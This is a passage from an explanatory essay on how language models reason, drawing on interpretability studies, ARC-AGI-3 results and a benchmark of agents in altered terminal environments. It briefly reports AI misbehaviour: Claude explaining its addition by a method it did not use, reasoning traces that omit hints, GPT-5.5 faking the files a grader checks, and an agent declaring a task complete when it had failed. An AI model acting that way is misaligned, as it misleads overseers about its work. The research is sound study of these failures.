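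Nikankin and colleagues found that Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and two Llama3 models do arithmetic by combining many simple rules, which they call a "bag of heuristics". In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough to produce most of the correct answers for each arithmetic operation. Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, while others respond when the first number is even. Each neuron slightly raises the probability of answers that fit its pattern, or passes information to later neurons that do so. The problem 226 − 68 matches many patterns at once, and the small increases add up in favour of 158. Nikankin and colleagues could match 91% of the important neurons to a recognisable pattern.

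The researchers tested the idea by switching neurons off. Removing all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fitted the heuristic's pattern, and by less on other problems. Other heuristics still supported the right answer, which limited the drop. Removing neurons from all the heuristics that applied to a single problem did much more damage than removing the same number of other neurons.

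This mechanism is neither memorisation nor a reliable algorithm. Llama3-8B reads every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, and about 500,000 additions stay within that range. If it had memorised them, each of the 3,200 neurons important for addition would have to cover more than 150 problems. The model also made mistakes when its heuristics gave the correct answer too little support, even though many of them applied. Reading numbers as single tokens may be partly responsible, because it gives the model no separate digits to add column by column. Nikankin and colleagues accept that a model that reads digits separately might work differently.

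*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) gives a more orderly account. It proposes that models represent a number as a point on a helix, which can record the number's size and its place in a repeating cycle. For example, the last digit of 6 + 9 can be found on a dial with ten marks, 36 degrees apart. The 6 is at 216 degrees and the 9 is at 324. Adding these angles gives 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180, and the mark at 180 is 5. The paper calls this the "Clock" algorithm, and reports that some layers build the helix for the sum and later layers turn it into an answer. Nikankin and colleagues had argued that similar cyclical features, found in earlier work, were only part of the mechanism. Both accounts could be partly right, since a neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 might get its information from such a dial.

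None of these methods involves carrying. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The internal features were the same as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add in a different way.

A chain of thought is weak evidence of how a model reached its answer, though it seems better than an explanation given afterwards, because the model writes it before answering and can use it. The model can also take steps that it doesn't write down, as Claude did in going from Dallas to Texas. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 reasoning models for such omissions by including hints in questions. The hints influenced 10,276 answers, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7%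 for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. These figures depend on the method used to judge the text, and a second method gave an average of 82.6%. A chain of thought that omits a hint may still describe other steps correctly, but a reader can't tell from the text alone what else is missing.

### An equation in place of the model's own vectors

In August 2026, McCoy and colleagues reported symbolic structure in how models represent a problem before they solve it. If a model represented "cats chase dogs" by adding up one vector for each word, "dogs chase cats" would have the same total. To distinguish the two sentences, a model has to record which word is in which position.

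One of the team, Paul Smolensky, had proposed a way to do this in 1990. It pairs each element, called a filler, with its position, called a role, and combines the pairs in one vector:

E = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Here f₁ is the vector for the first filler and r₁ is the vector for its role. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, and W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result. In a simple case, the letters A, B and C are the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the role "first" is (1, 0) and the role "second" is (0, 1). The pair CA is then 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1), and AC is (1, 3).

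Language models are not designed with this equation built in. McCoy and colleagues fitted it to the vectors that a trained network produced, then replaced the network's vectors with the equation's. If the network still answered correctly, the equation had preserved the information needed to answer. The equation can represent only a narrow range of structures, so it could easily have failed this test, and it often did when the roles were badly chosen.

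Their main subject was GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, which they tested in four domains:

| Domain | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Solve problems such as 7 + −6 × 3 |
| Logic | Pick the conclusion that follows from two premises |
| Computer code | Predict the output of a short Python program |
| Language | Make a sentence passive, put it in the present tense or turn it into a question |

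For each task, researchers replaced the vectors for the problem at every layer, leaving only those for the prompt's fixed wording unchanged. GPT-OSS did almost as well as before. Its largest drop in accuracy was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic.

They then edited single parts of the representation. For the equation −2 + 3 × −4, they subtracted the vector for 3 in its position and added the vector for 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. They could also change an element's role. When they gave the model "The economists stopped the polite tourists" and moved "polite" from the object to the subject, it usually behaved as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%.

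McCoy and colleagues tested whether the model represents words and positions separately or has a memorised item for each word in each position, such as "polite describing the subject". They fitted the equation without certain combinations, then tested it on them. If words and positions were not separate, the equation could do no better than chance at placing the missing words. With n missing words, chance is one in n!, or one in six for three words. The equation did much better than that on every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic. This is close to the systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought networks were not guaranteed to have.

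GPT-OSS is a reasoning model, so reinforcement learning may have contributed to its symbols. But the team found the same type of structure in seven language models when they examined the vector for the full stop after a list or sentence. Two of these, GPT-2-XL and Pythia-12b, were trained only to predict text, which is direct evidence against the strong form of the training premise.

The result is limited because the researchers had to propose the roles themselves and the problems were short and regular. The equation also describes how GPT-OSS represents a problem, not how it calculates the answer. The model could represent 7 + −6 × 3 in symbols and then solve it with a bag of heuristics. Arithmetic was the weakest case both for the replacement and for new combinations, which may be a sign of this.

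The symbols are also approximate. The team trained a small network to reconstruct complex sentences from GPT-OSS's vectors for the full stop. It got 71% of the sentences exactly right from the middle layer's real vectors and 96% from the equation's version of them. McCoy and colleagues infer that the real vectors hold a noisy copy of the structure and that the equation removes the noise. They conclude that networks are almost, but not quite, symbol systems.

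Symbolic representations also do not guarantee success on new combinations. In earlier research, networks trained on sentences in which "hedgehog" appeared only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may form well-organised representations only for combinations in its training data. If so, the training premise could be false while something like the limit premise is still true.

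### Orbits without Newton's law

In the seventeenth century Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which allowed him to predict their positions. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Vafa and colleagues asked which of these a network would learn. They trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, giving it only the positions of the sun and planets over time. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means a perfect fit.

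The team then trained the model a little further to predict the forces on the planets. If it had been using Newton's law all along, it should have needed few examples, but its predictions were poor. The team had a program search for the formula that best described these predictions in five samples of solar systems. It found a different wrong formula for each sample, such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and three of the five left out distance. The program had to return some formula, so the model probably didn't contain such cosines, and more likely its predictions followed no simple law. When the predictions came from a comparison method that used the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's formula in all five samples.

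Models trained on the board game Othello had a similar gap. Their preferred moves were nearly always legal, but when the team trained them to reconstruct the board, they often put discs in the wrong places. The legal moves on these incorrect boards still frequently matched those on the real ones. The models had learned enough of the board to predict which moves could come next, which was all their training had rewarded. This training also helped with other tasks. A transformer that had it learned to identify which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch.

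The orbit model had not been trained on any physics texts, so the team also tried o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model the positions of a planet at 450 times and the force at ten of them, without mentioning that the numbers were forces. Most of their force predictions for the remaining times were poor. These models can state Newton's law, so the difficulty was recognising that it applied. The team did not give people the same unlabelled table for comparison.

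Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the orbit result to the model's design. That model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so it had to learn from data that neighbouring bins were close together. They used ordinary numbers instead and varied how many past positions the model could see. When it saw 100 earlier positions, probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it saw only two, probes recovered the force almost perfectly (about 0.999). The model that saw more positions made better predictions, which may be why training favoured ellipses.

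This evidence comes only from probes, and nobody altered the ellipse inside the model to see whether its predictions changed. If Liu and colleagues are right, though, their model had learned a rule, but not the one physicists hoped for. Kepler's rule is true of any planet orbiting a star, but it doesn't describe forces.

### Which documents support an answer

Researchers can also trace an answer back to the training documents that made it more likely. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) did this for two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model, they ranked 5 million documents by the estimated change in an answer's probability if training had given each document slightly more weight.

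For factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. Some of the missing answers and intermediate steps were elsewhere in the 5 million documents, but the documents containing them had little influence.

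The influential documents for mathematics tended to show a method. When the models calculated the slope of a line between two points, for instance, they drew on pages that gave the formula or a short program for it. A document that helped with one slope problem usually helped with others that had different numbers. So the models had learned a procedure from examples of it and were not looking up answers.

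Ruis and colleagues could search only a small sample of the training data, so more influential documents may lie outside it. They think this is unlikely to reverse the result, because the documents they found were clearly relevant. They also tested only simple problems that the models could solve reliably, and the data contained most of the procedures for solving them. Their finding counts against the idea that models retrieve answers, but it doesn't show that a model can devise a method that nobody has written down.

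### What is left of the training premise

Training instils more than surface regularities in these models. Researchers can move an adjective from one noun to another inside GPT-OSS, or replace Texas with California inside Claude, and the output changes as it would if the model were applying a rule to whatever filled that slot. Statistics about which words occur together would not predict that change. The evidence does fit a weaker premise, that training instils whatever works well enough on the training data. In some cases that is a general operation, and in others it is a collection of heuristics or an incomplete record of the discs on an Othello board.

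The choice between rules and patterns also looks too simple. One of the patterns Claude completes, "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5", is also a rule of arithmetic without exceptions. It differs from column addition mainly in scope, because it gives only the last digit. A pupil, or a model that writes out its working, could do column addition by recalling such patterns at each step.

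These experiments used fairly small or old models, and outsiders can't examine the strongest models of late 2026 in the same way. Even in the models they can examine, researchers have explained selected answers to short questions, not the hundreds of decisions an agent makes in a long task. When they know that a model contains both slots and shortcuts, they still can't predict which it will use when a familiar command stops working.

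## Agents in games with unstated rules

Researchers can give a model tasks where its shortcuts don't help and watch what it does, rather than predict whether it will reason or complete patterns. The best-known attempts are the ARC-AGI tests, which Chollet began in 2019 and the ARC Prize Foundation now runs. They bear on the limit premise because the designers try to make every task unlike the others, and on the failure premise because members of the public take the same tests.

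In ARC-AGI-1, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule. Chollet and colleagues report that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles. GPT-4o scored 5%. In the December 2024 ARC Prize post *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, Chollet explained low scores like GPT-4o's with a strong version of the limit premise. He described a language model as a store of small programs that retrieves the one matching the prompt, so it can do familiar tasks but "cannot adapt to novelty". He made an exception for o3, OpenAI's new reasoning model, because he thought it searched for new programs while it worked on a puzzle.

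ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has harder puzzles, which take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds. The winner of that year's competition solved 24% of them. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Practice on similar puzzles may have inflated these scores. For ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the Foundation replaced the puzzles with games and deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones.

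### What the games ask of a player

*ARC-AGI-3* describes 135 games that the Foundation's developers made by hand. Of these, 25 are public demonstrations. The other 110 are private and harder, with 55 for testing commercial models and 55 for a competition. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, and the player has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. The prompt includes "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and instructions for replying, but not the rules. The designers also left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so knowing about human culture doesn't help.

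In the game ls20, the player carries a symbol and has to make it match a target. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes some of the game's rules: touching certain markers rotates the symbol or changes its colour, moving uses up energy, and each refuelling station works only once. A new player knows none of this and has to discover it by pressing keys.

The Foundation calls its score Relative Human Action Efficiency, and calculates it level by level:

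level score = (human actions / agent's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

The human number is the upper median among the people who completed the level, which is the third-place result if four or five people completed it. A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, so level 6 counts six times as much as level 1. Levels that the agent doesn't finish score zero.

Suppose a game has six levels and people take 10 actions on each. An agent finishes level 1 in 10 actions, level 2 in 20 and level 3 in 40, then gets stuck. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, and its score for the game is

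(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625) / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) = 1.6875 / 21 ≈ 8%

So an agent can finish half the levels and score 8%. One that finished every level but always took twice as many actions as people would score 25%. An agent with a low score may therefore have made a good deal of progress, but one that scores under 1% is unlikely to have made much. Even an agent that matched people on the first level of every six-level game and finished no others would score 1/21, or about 4.8%.

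### How people did

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* covers 458 members of the public who played at a test centre in San Francisco. Nobody played the same game twice. They received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished.

The Foundation states that humans can solve 100% of the games. This is true of people as a group, because the Foundation kept a game only if at least two testers, usually out of about ten, finished it. On the public games, individual testers finished the game in only 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from logs of human play that the average tester scored 48%.

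The two claims are compatible because the player who scores 100% is a composite. The baseline for each level comes only from people who completed that level, which excludes anyone who got stuck. The forum post *momom2's shortform* calls the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers picked a measure that would produce a striking result. That is a fair complaint about the slogan, but 48% is still roughly a hundred times the best model's score at launch, though the 48% probably came from easier games.

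Some human testers may also have failed only because they gave up early. They had about 20 minutes for each game, but the median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes. Models might likewise do better under other conditions.

### Three ways to fail

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50%. Two newer models scored lower that spring, GPT-5.5 with 0.43% and Opus 4.7 with 0.18%. ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 of these two models' runs on the public games for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May. They wrote out a winning strategy for each game, had coding agents compare it with the models' written reasoning, and checked the findings by hand.

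The most common failure was noticing what an action did without working out what it was for. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern. By its fourth step, Opus 4.7 had found that one key rotated the bucket, and by its sixth, that another poured paint. It never combined the two facts, and it scored zero.

Models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 mistook the symbol-matching game ls20 for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, and also scored zero. In other runs, the models brought up Tetris, Pong, Frogger and Sokoban, then used their actions to test ideas from those games.

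Finally, a model could win a level without understanding why. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions despite the false belief that a click teleported its character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them. Opus wrongly concluded that clicking each target would fill it, and never recovered.

The sceptics would predict the Breakout mistake, because a surface resemblance determined what the model tried. People also compare new games to old ones, but they usually drop the comparison when no ball appears. The other two failures are harder to interpret, because combining two facts and giving up a false belief both depend on remembering what happened, and the harness seriously affected memory. The reasoning text is also imperfect evidence. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the scored runs, so ARC Prize studied separate runs that prompted it to describe its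 thinking.

### From under 1% to 100%

Scores rose quickly from July. The table shows results on the private games that the Foundation uses for commercial models. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and compacts the conversation when it gets long. Most of the scores come from ARC Prize, but the standard-harness scores for October and November come from *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report (Faisal, 2026).

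| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Many reports of GPT-6's launch compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different harnesses, and that the fair comparison is between GPT-6's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which come from the same one. That is still an eightfold rise in two months, so better models must explain a large part of the change.

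Other models released in the same months scored below 6%. In October, Claude Haiku 5.5 got 2.82% and a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got 5.81%. In November, Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, got 2.55%, although it had solved 81.7% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. Inkling's skill at working out rules from still pictures evidently didn't carry over to working them out by acting. ARC Prize's table doesn't list the harness used for each score, so differences in harness may explain some of the gap between these models and the leaders.

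ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, the September model, invented a shorthand for each game. In one with bars that stretch and shrink, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for changing the lengths of two coloured bars in the right order. Other notes recorded where to click on the screen for each operation, so Astra had written down both the rules and the plan. In the spring runs, Opus 4.7 had seen what the keys did in cd82 but never used it to make a plan.

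With the provider adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The Foundation had expected that even a model that solved the games would need much more exploration than people. But the measure doesn't count Astra's thinking, which was expensive. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, whereas the Foundation paid its testers around $13 for each game they attempted.

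### Memory between moves

OpenAI's engineers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly at games. They found two causes in the official harness. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each time from only its past moves and brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Each screen has 4,096 cells and takes at least one character per cell, so the record could hold at most about 42 screens.

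The same limit may help explain Opus 4.7's trouble with ka59. Opus 4.7 needed 37 actions for the first level. If its harness had this limit, its record of that level would have started to disappear early in the second, while its theory about clicking could have stayed in its notes. It would then have lacked the observations it needed to check the theory.

OpenAI changed both settings, so the harness kept the model's reasoning and compacted old messages instead of deleting them. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but the Foundation found an even larger effect when it ran Astra with the old settings and the new ones.

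Preserved reasoning doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. In one of the Foundation's results, Astra scored 35.2% in the standard harness and 96.7% with the adapter, both with its reasoning effort set to "none". At that setting there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain probably came from keeping a better record of the game.

The Foundation defends its standard harness by arguing that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The harness also gives every company's model the same interface. These are good reasons for reporting the lower score. But the failure premise compares agents with people, and the adapter is fairer for that comparison because the human testers could remember their thoughts between moves.

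Part of the difficulty in spring may also have been visual. *DiG-bench* (2026), a set of text games with hidden rules, includes a side experiment that imitates five of the public ARC-AGI-3 games with short strings of characters instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the official test, cleared every level of all five imitations. The copies weren't exact, because some of the original puzzles are spatial, and they may have been easier. The Foundation had argued that perception wasn't the obstacle, since a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game. However, that harness let the model run Python code on the grid, and the code could have handled some of the perception.

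### Writing a program of the game

Zeng and colleagues' harness, Schema, goes further than restoring memory. The model has to write its theory of the game as a program, P, which predicts what each action will do:

(next screen, updated memory) = P(memory, current screen, action)

The harness replays every past move through the program and reports the ones whose results the program predicts incorrectly. The model revises the program until it matches them all. The model then sets a target, such as finishing the level, and the harness uses the program to search for a series of actions that reaches it. The harness carries out this plan one action at a time. At the first wrong prediction, it discards the rest of the plan and gives the model the unexpected result.

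Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% on the public games in Claude Code, an ordinary coding harness that lets it keep notes and run programs. In Schema it scored 99.2%. It finished all 25 games and used 57% as many actions as the human baseline. To find out which parts mattered, Zeng and colleagues removed them one at a time and ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten games that had taken people the most actions:

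| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Theory in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No checking against past moves | 62.3% |
| No search for plans | 59.2% |
| No stop after a wrong prediction | 52.4% |

Removing the stop caused the biggest loss. In the second level of ls20, the agent without it assumed that refuelling stations could be reused. When its predictions started to fail, it continued with the same plan for 42 more actions, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy. Across the ten games, 58% of this version's actions came after a prediction had failed. So Opus 4.8 had difficulty noticing when events contradicted its predictions, and Schema's software detected this for it.

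The harness supplied only a general routine of comparing, searching and stopping, and the model had to work out the rules of each game and what had gone wrong. Zeng and colleagues also used the routine outside these games, on MazeBench, a world of 256 connected rooms. In one room, GPT-6 Astra learned that a player on ice slides until something stops it. About 25,000 actions later, after the harness had compacted its history at least 20 times, Astra met a new ice maze, planned a 38-action route through it and completed it without a wrong prediction. Zeng and colleagues conclude that frontier models "do not lack the ability to understand unfamiliar environments" but need the right harness to use it.

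Their 99.2% deserves some caution because it comes from the public games. The Foundation doesn't accept public scores as a measure of progress, and released a program that gets 100% on those games by replaying human moves. The Duke harness shows a milder form of this problem. Its designers developed it on three public games, and although it worked very well on one other game, it left Opus 4.6 at 0% on bp35. Zeng, Wang and colleagues had earlier announced a score of about 99% in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, which they got by rerunning the weak games with a second model and keeping the better result. The 99.2% in the later paper comes from Fable 5 alone.

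NVIDIA (2026) reports a similar jump with AVO, a general coding agent with long-term memory and a supervisor that can step in when progress stalls. Running Claude Opus 5, AVO completed all 183 levels of the public games and scored 100%, compared with what NVIDIA calls a 30% baseline. That baseline matches Opus 5's official score on the private games, which are harder, so AVO probably accounts for less than the full 70-point gain.

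The ARC Prize 2026 competition is a stricter test of harnesses, because entries run offline on private games. The Foundation announced the results on December 4. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%. In June, the team had won an interim prize with a small open model that played by writing and running Python. They had also found that hand-designed tools made it worse. Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25%, up from 24% for the previous year's winner.

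Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes another leading entry, which scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard with an open model on a single graphics card. The agent tests guesses about the rules a few actions at a time, and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the guesses it has ruled out. Frieder attributes the score to many design and training choices combined rather than to any one component. Keeping a record of rejected guesses contrasts with what happened in ka59, where a false belief survived in a new form.

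### Practice on similar games

Training on games that imitate the benchmark's could also have raised the scores, as the Foundation feared from the start. Zeng and colleagues note that models whose training data end before the benchmark's release score at most 30% in the official harness. The higher scores may therefore be due to training on text about the public games or on similar games.

Other evidence suggests that such practice isn't the main explanation. DiG-bench came out in August, only weeks before GPT-6 Astra, and its games are strings of letters and symbols, so training on coloured grids should help little with them. Yet Astra won 19 of the 21 public games in a basic harness and all 21 in Schema. Practice alone also can't easily explain the gap between Anthropic's models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.44% on ARC-AGI-3 in late September, and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82%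 nine days later. If Anthropic had a stock of imitation games, it could have used them to train both models.

None of this shows that the games are unlike everything in Astra's training, which will have covered many video games. But people bring experience of games too. And if the premise that models are limited to what resembles their training counts such a loose resemblance, it gave nobody a reason to expect models to go from under 1% to 100% in eight months.

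### What the scores do to the failure premise

In May, ARC-AGI-3 was strong evidence for the failure premise. The average tester scored about 48% and the best models less than 1%, on games that require no special knowledge. By September, the premise no longer held for the strongest models on this test. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% even in the standard harness, which has poor memory. That is well above the average tester's score, and the games were harder. The premise still seems to hold for Haiku 5.5, Inkling 2 Small and many others, at least in the harnesses that the Foundation used. As with the leap-year question, being a language model can't by itself explain the failures.

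The spring results partly measured the model's note-taking rather than its reasoning, because the harness discarded its thoughts after each move. Nobody has published a run of GPT-5.5 on the private games with its memory restored, so we don't know how much this affected its 0.43% score. GPT-5.6 Sol still scored below the average tester after OpenAI restored its memory, so the harness was only part of the problem.

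The Foundation calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change" and accepts that it passed the test, but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The Foundation had already said at launch that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. In January, Chollet and colleagues had described machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" as science fiction. Eight months later, by the Foundation's own measure, Astra adapted efficiently to small new worlds. The Foundation plans to release its next test, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027. It will test innovation by setting tasks that require new ideas.

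The Foundation also points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals. An agent that discovers how a key works in ls20 can rely on that knowledge for the rest of the game. The agent with the read-only directory had learned that /workspace reliably accepted new files, but it ran into trouble when that stopped being true.

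## Agents whose working environment changes

In September 2026, Singh and colleagues published a large test of what agents do when an assumption they rely on stops being true. The tasks are ordinary command-line jobs, such as starting a server or repairing a program that installs packages. Each task has two versions, one in which the usual approach works and one in which it doesn't. The results are mainly relevant to the failure premise, that agents fail under changes that would not trouble a person.

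### How to break a working plan

Random changes to an environment make a poor test, because many of them either don't affect the agent's plan or make the task impossible. Singh and colleagues therefore derive each change from a plan that works, and use GPT-5.5 for every step that needs a model.

GPT-5.5 first attempts a task eight times. If at least one attempt succeeds, it reads the attempts and lists the assumptions behind them. In one task, for example, successful attempts started a server with the command nohup, which keeps a program running after the user logs out. GPT-5.5 then proposes changes that would break one of these assumptions and builds an environment with the change. In this case, it added a fake nohup that the system finds before the real one and that does not start the server, though the server can still be started without nohup.

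The researchers first confirm that the old reference solution fails in the altered environment and that a revised one succeeds. GPT-5.5 then makes eight new attempts with no hint about the change, and at least one must succeed. The researchers discard the task if GPT-5.5 cheats in any attempt, for instance by faking the files that the grading script looks for.

The broken assumptions are about what the agent will find, which tools it has, what it is allowed to do and how its actions work. The final test has 345 pairs of tasks from three collections: 140 from Endless Terminals, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2. GPT-5.5 rated how likely each change was to occur in practice and gave 72% of them at least four out of five. A model's ratings are weak evidence of what goes wrong in real offices, but many of the published examples are believable, such as a script that won't start because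 its first line has a Windows-style line ending.

### What the changes cost

Singh and colleagues measure three success rates: P_base on the original task, P_novel on the changed task, and P_disc on the changed task when the instructions disclose the change. From these they calculate the adaptation gap and two further measures:

adaptation gap = P_base − P_novel

disclosure gain = P_disc − P_novel

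recovery fraction = disclosure gain / adaptation gap

On Endless Terminals, the seven models had an average success rate of 84.1% on the original tasks and 53.4% on the changed ones, an adaptation gap of 30.7 points. Telling the models about the change recovered 71.7% of the gap on average. For a model with exactly these average scores, that would be a gain of about 22 points, from 53.4% to about 75%. Even knowing about the change, the model would still score about 9 points lower than on the original tasks.

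| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% → 74.5% | 93.2% → 71.7% | 88.8% → 79.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% → 61.9% | 65.0% → 39.5% | 75.9% → 46.6% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 92.7% → 74.7% | 83.6% → 58.3% | 73.8% → 61.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.4% → 74.2% | 70.2% → 49.3% | 66.0% → 54.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% → 29.4% | 52.7% → 17.6% | 28.0% → 13.3% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% → 35.5% | 48.3% → 16.6% | 40.0% → 16.6% |
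| Mistral Large 3 | 64.5% → 23.6% | 32.4% → 10.3% | 21.1% → 6.9% |
| Average | 84.1% → 53.4% | 63.6% → 37.6% | 56.2% → 39.8% |

Every model did worse on the changed tasks in all three collections. The drop in points can understate the effect on a model that started with a low score. On Terminal-Bench 2, Mistral Large 3 lost about 14 points, two thirds of its score, while GPT-5.5 lost 9 points, a tenth of its score.

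Models that did better in the familiar environment did not always do better in the changed one. GPT-5.4-mini scored slightly higher than Kimi 2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash on the original Endless Terminals tasks, but more than 12 points lower than both on the changed ones. GPT-OSS-120B and Grok-4.20 also swapped places. Sceptics would expect such reversals if some models owe more of their scores to habit than others do.

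But the same table is evidence against the idea that agents only replay familiar plans. GPT-5.5 still completed three quarters of the changed Endless Terminals tasks, even though the old reference solution fails on all of them. The models rarely succeeded by avoiding the changed component, which went untouched in at most 2.7% of any model's successful runs.

More reasoning helped two of the three models that Singh and colleagues tested at several effort levels. Going from low to high effort raised GPT-5.4-mini's success on changed tasks from 41.5% to 61.9%, and GPT-OSS-120B's from 22.2% to 35.3%. GPT-OSS-120B improved almost as much on the original tasks, so the gap between the two narrowed only from 52.8 to 48.9 points. Kimi 2.6 did best at medium effort and lost about four points at high effort.

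The disclosed version described the change without suggesting what to do about it. With this information, all seven models recovered between 59.2% and 82.1% of the performance they had lost. So in most of the failed cases, the agents probably had the skill to complete the task but had difficulty working out that the usual plan wouldn't work.

### From noticing a change to revising the plan

Singh and colleagues divided adaptation into stages to find out where agents got stuck. An agent observes a change when evidence of it appears in the terminal. It recognises the change when it treats that evidence as unexpected, and diagnoses it when it identifies the cause well enough to act. It counts as having revised its strategy only when a new approach gets past the obstacle.

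In one task, an agent had to read a list of three software releases and write one configuration file for each. The altered list repeated its header line before the third release, so a script that skipped only the first line produced four files. GPT-OSS-120B made this mistake in two runs. Both times it reported that there were four files instead of three, but it diagnosed the cause only once. In that run, it read the list, found the extra header and started again. In the other, it blamed a blank line without checking, tried to delete a file but used the wrong name, saw that there were still four files and declared the task complete.

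The same difference appears between models on the changed Endless Terminals tasks:

| Stage reached | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the change | 80.6% of runs | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed it | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised the strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |

Grok-4.20 recognised the change as often as GPT-5.5 did, but in about a third of those cases it never worked out the cause. In 40.7% of its runs, it at least once repeated an approach that had just failed, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5. After repeating a failed approach once, it did so again on the next step 45% of the time.

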